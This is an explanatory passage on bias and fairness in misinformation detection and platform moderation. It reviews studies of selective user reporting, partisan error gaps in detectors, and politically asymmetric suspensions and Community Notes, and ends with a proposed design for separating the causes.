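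Kallus and Zhou describe one cause of unequal values as "disparate benefit of the doubt". For example, users might report the first group's posts on slight suspicion, but the second group's only when they look very dubious. The second group's reported posts would then look much worse than its usual posts. To avoid wrongly flagging too many of those reported posts, the developer would have to set a lenient threshold for all of the second group's posts. The first group would still have more of its true posts wrongly flagged.

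Kallus and Zhou illustrated the problem with records of New York police stops of people suspected of carrying a weapon. They trained a model to predict which of these people were innocent, then set thresholds so that it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. After they weighted the data to match the city's population, the estimated share of innocent people targeted was still 11% for white people, but 14% for Black people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

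The population estimates depend on a strong assumption, because the police had no records of people they didn't stop. Kallus and Zhou assumed that, within each precinct and racial group, those people would have had the same recorded features, including the grounds for suspicion, as the people who were stopped.

The weighting they used can also correct the audit in the example, if the platform knows enough about the unreported posts. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 25% of true posts with a heated tone and none with a calm tone.

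| | First group, heated | First group, calm | Second group, heated | Second group, calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True posts | 500 | 500 | 260 | 740 |
| Reported posts | 400 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Weight of each reported post | 1.25 | 5 | 3.25 | 37 |
| Reported posts wrongly flagged | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Weighted number wrongly flagged | 125 | 0 | 65 | 0 |

Each group's weights add up to 1,000, so the weighted rates are the correct 12.5% and 6.5%. But the second group's rate relies on giving 20 calm posts a weight of 37 each. The method also assumes that labels are missing at random given a post's group and tone. An organised campaign to report one group's accurate posts would break that assumption.

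### Who benefits when users train the system

Selection also affects who benefits from fact-checking. Neumann and Wolczynski (2023), in *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?*, simulated a system that learns from users which claims are worth checking. They used real Twitter follower links among three communities: a majority with about three quarters of the users, a minority, and a small group they treated as experts. Each of the ten runs included a random 15% of these users, about 13,500 people.

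The simulated users discussed two topics, one more important to the majority and the other to the minority. Both communities were poorly informed about both topics, while the experts were well informed. Users passed on true and false claims, and what they read changed their beliefs. Partway through, a model learned to predict which claims users would consider worth checking. Its inputs were how far each claim had spread and how well connected its spreaders and readers were. Fact-checkers then reviewed the claims it ranked highest and removed the false ones.

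Neumann and Wolczynski measured how much fact-checking improved users' beliefs compared with a run without it, giving more weight to the topics each user cared about. They varied how the system chose claims for training, who labelled them, and how fact-checkers used the predictions.

| Choice | Benefit to the majority | Benefit to the minority | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on the most viral claims overall | 0.024 | 0.018 | 1.33 |
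| Train on equal numbers of viral claims from each community | 0.041 | 0.022 | 1.86 |
| Labels from random users | 0.017 | 0.010 | 1.70 |
| Labels from equal numbers of users in each community | 0.031 | 0.017 | 1.82 |
| Labels from the experts | 0.048 | 0.032 | 1.50 |
| Check the top claims overall | 0.035 | 0.018 | 1.94 |
| Check the top claims on each topic | 0.029 | 0.022 | 1.32 |

Balancing the training claims or the labellers helped both communities, but helped the majority more. Checking the top claims on each topic narrowed the gap most, raising the minority's benefit from 0.018 to 0.022 but lowering the majority's from 0.035 to 0.029.

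One likely reason balanced training wasn't enough is that the system multiplied each claim's predicted check-worthiness by its predicted reach. A hoax that mainly interests a small community reaches fewer people, so it could rank low even if the model gave it a high score for check-worthiness.

Neumann and Wolczynski say their results can help rank the options but don't predict the size of real effects. As they describe the labelling, poorly informed users are more likely than experts to mark false claims as worth checking, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the experts' labels worked best.

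### Gaps measured in detectors

Most measurements of real detectors concern political leaning and classifiers that use only text. *Toward Fairness in Misinformation Detection Algorithms* (Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues, 2022) tested five such classifiers on about 102,000 articles from 24 partisan news sites, giving each article the credibility label of its site. The most accurate classifier labelled right-leaning articles real 0.60 times as often as left-leaning ones. The paper treated any ratio below 0.8 as evidence of bias, following a standard from US discrimination law.

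The ratio mostly reflects the training labels. About 71% of the left-leaning articles and 39% of the right-leaning ones came from sites labelled credible, so a classifier that reproduced every label would have a ratio of 0.55. The published figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 14% of the left-leaning articles labelled real and 16% of the right-leaning ones, and missed between 9% and 10% of the articles labelled fake in each group. Its error rates were therefore similar for both groups, even though it called left-leaning articles real much more often.

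The choice of sites also had a large effect. Two sites, the Drudge Report and Instapundit, supplied more than half of the right-leaning articles, and all of their articles were labelled fake. Without them, about 83% of the right-leaning articles would have been labelled real, a higher share than among left-leaning articles.

Park and colleagues then applied a correction that classifies borderline articles as real if they are right-leaning and fake if they are left-leaning. This raised the ratio from 0.60 to 0.93 but lowered accuracy from 87.9% to 82.7%. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, because the labels differ so much between the two sides that the classifier has to depart from them to produce similar rates.

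Those site labels may be poor measures of individual articles. For the 2023 paper *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues had journalism researchers individually assess 1,000 articles from the same collection. The site labels predicted an article's political leaning fairly well, but predicted its credibility little better than chance. Error rates calculated from site labels therefore can't show whether a detector treats accurate articles from each side equally.

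Verhoeven and colleagues found that their models sometimes wrongly flagged reliable right-leaning publishers nearly twice as often as reliable publishers on the left or in the centre. This result relies on labels for whole publishers.

There is much less direct evidence about detectors that use social connections. The closest comes from Neo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fair Graph Anomaly Detection*. They linked 9,892 Reddit users who had posted in the same community within 24 hours of each other, and 47,712 Twitter users according to who followed whom. They then tested whether four methods that search such graphs for unusual users, without learning from labels, found the users who had shared more links to misinformation sites than to real news sites.

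On Reddit, the most accurate method, VGOD, had an AUC of 0.72 (0.5 is chance). The share of misinformation spreaders it found differed by 47 percentage points between left-leaning and right-leaning users. Two other methods had gaps of about six points but lower AUCs, of 0.61. Removing political leaning from the Reddit data left VGOD's gap at 47 points, probably because users' posts and connections still revealed their leaning. On Twitter, VGOD's gap was 11 points.

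These gaps are in how well the methods found spreaders, not in how often they wrongly flagged innocent users. Neo and colleagues also inferred both political leaning and misinformation sharing from the links users posted. The two overlapped so closely on Reddit that left-leaning spreaders were a minority, so the estimate for them is less certain.

The argument that classifiers trained on both engagement and fact-checkers' labels are unfair between groups rests mostly on inference. Karnam and colleagues' system did worse on posts by cold users, so it would probably make more errors about a group whose members rarely appear in the training data. Cheng and colleagues' formulas use propensities that don't vary by user, so they can't correct for one group seeing less than another. Neither experiment compared error rates between social groups, so the size of these effects is unknown.

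### Unequal sanctions under neutral rules

Public arguments about bias usually concern how often a platform sanctions each side. That rate depends on what each side posts as well as on the platform's errors. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 5% of true ones in both groups. If 20% of the first group's posts and 5% of the second's are false, it will flag 20% of the first group's posts and about 9% of the second's.

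Although the classifier has identical error rates for the two groups, each group could make an accurate complaint about it. The classifier flags the first group's posts more than twice as often as the second's, but 54% of the flags on the second group's posts are wrong, compared with 20% for the first.

In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined whether differences in behaviour could explain suspensions on Twitter. They studied 9,000 users who had shared hashtags supporting Donald Trump or Joe Biden in October 2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of those who used the Trump hashtag and 4.5% of those who used the Biden hashtag, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024).

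The users who shared the Trump hashtag had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Mosleh and colleagues compared quality ratings of 60 sites from eight professional fact-checkers with ratings from politically balanced groups of laypeople. Both sets of ratings produced the same pattern, so partisan bias among the fact-checkers is unlikely to explain it. The researchers found similar associations in seven other datasets, which included data from 16 countries.

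The researchers also simulated a rule that ignores politics and gives users a 1% chance of suspension each time they share a low-quality link. After n such links, a user's chance of having been suspended is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4.9% for five links and 18.2% for 20. When link quality is based on the laypeople's ratings, the rule would suspend 2.41 times as many users of the Trump hashtag as of the Biden one, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm*.

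Twitter's actual ratio was higher, at 4.4. The difference doesn't prove bias, because Twitter also suspended accounts for other reasons and may have punished repeated violations more severely than the simulated rule did. Mosleh and colleagues claim only that unequal suspensions alone can't show whether a platform is biased, and they don't rule out that Twitter was.

*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) looked at individual posts, using English-language Community Notes from January 2023 to June 2024. Republicans' posts received 60% of the 218,382 proposed notes. They received 70% of the 19,569 notes that X's algorithm rated helpful, 2.3 times as many as Democrats' posts.

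The imbalance grew after X applied its requirement for agreement across viewpoints, which should have reduced it if the first figure came only from Democrats reporting their opponents. A larger number of Republican posts couldn't explain the imbalance either, because Democrats posted more in a random sample of 474,394 posts. But the requirement applies only after somebody has proposed a note, so it can't be used to measure how many misleading posts by each side never received one.

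### Telling the explanations apart

A platform could flag one group's posts more often than another's for at least four reasons. The group may post more false content, its posts may reach more people, users may report its posts more readily, or raters may judge them more harshly. The platform could separate these causes in three steps, keeping each earlier step in place. It would first show every post to the same number of randomly chosen users. It would then have fact-checkers review a random sample of posts, whether or not anyone had reported them. Finally, it would have a politically balanced group of raters judge that sample without seeing who wrote each post.

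| Cause of the gap | Equal, random exposure | Random sample checked | Balanced raters who can't see the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group posts more false content | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| One group's posts reach more people | Gap disappears | Gap disappears | Gap disappears |
| Users report one group more readily | Gap remains | Gap disappears | Gap disappears |
| Raters judge one group more harshly | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap disappears |

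If several causes operate at once, the gap should shrink in stages. The difference that remains would come from what the groups post.

Mosleh and colleagues provide good evidence that biased raters are not the whole explanation, and Renault and colleagues provide some evidence against selective reporting. Neither study held exposure fixed. If Republicans' posts had more views, for example, more people would have had a chance to propose notes on them. Selection by professional fact-checkers is a separate possibility. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) reports asymmetries in which false statements about politicians get picked up by US fact-checkers.

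Exposure can also affect what people share, since someone who sees more low-quality links has more chances to share them. In *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation*, Rao, Morstatter and Lerman (2022) found that conservatives discussing COVID-19 on Twitter were more likely both to see and to share misinformation. But they estimated exposure from retweets, so their data can't cleanly separate what people saw from what they chose to share.

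A rule that sanctions people for each low-quality link they share would treat everyone consistently, whatever their feeds contained. But a classifier that uses sharing history to assess new posts might learn to rate users who see many low-quality links as less reliable, even if they don't share a larger fraction of what they see than other users do.
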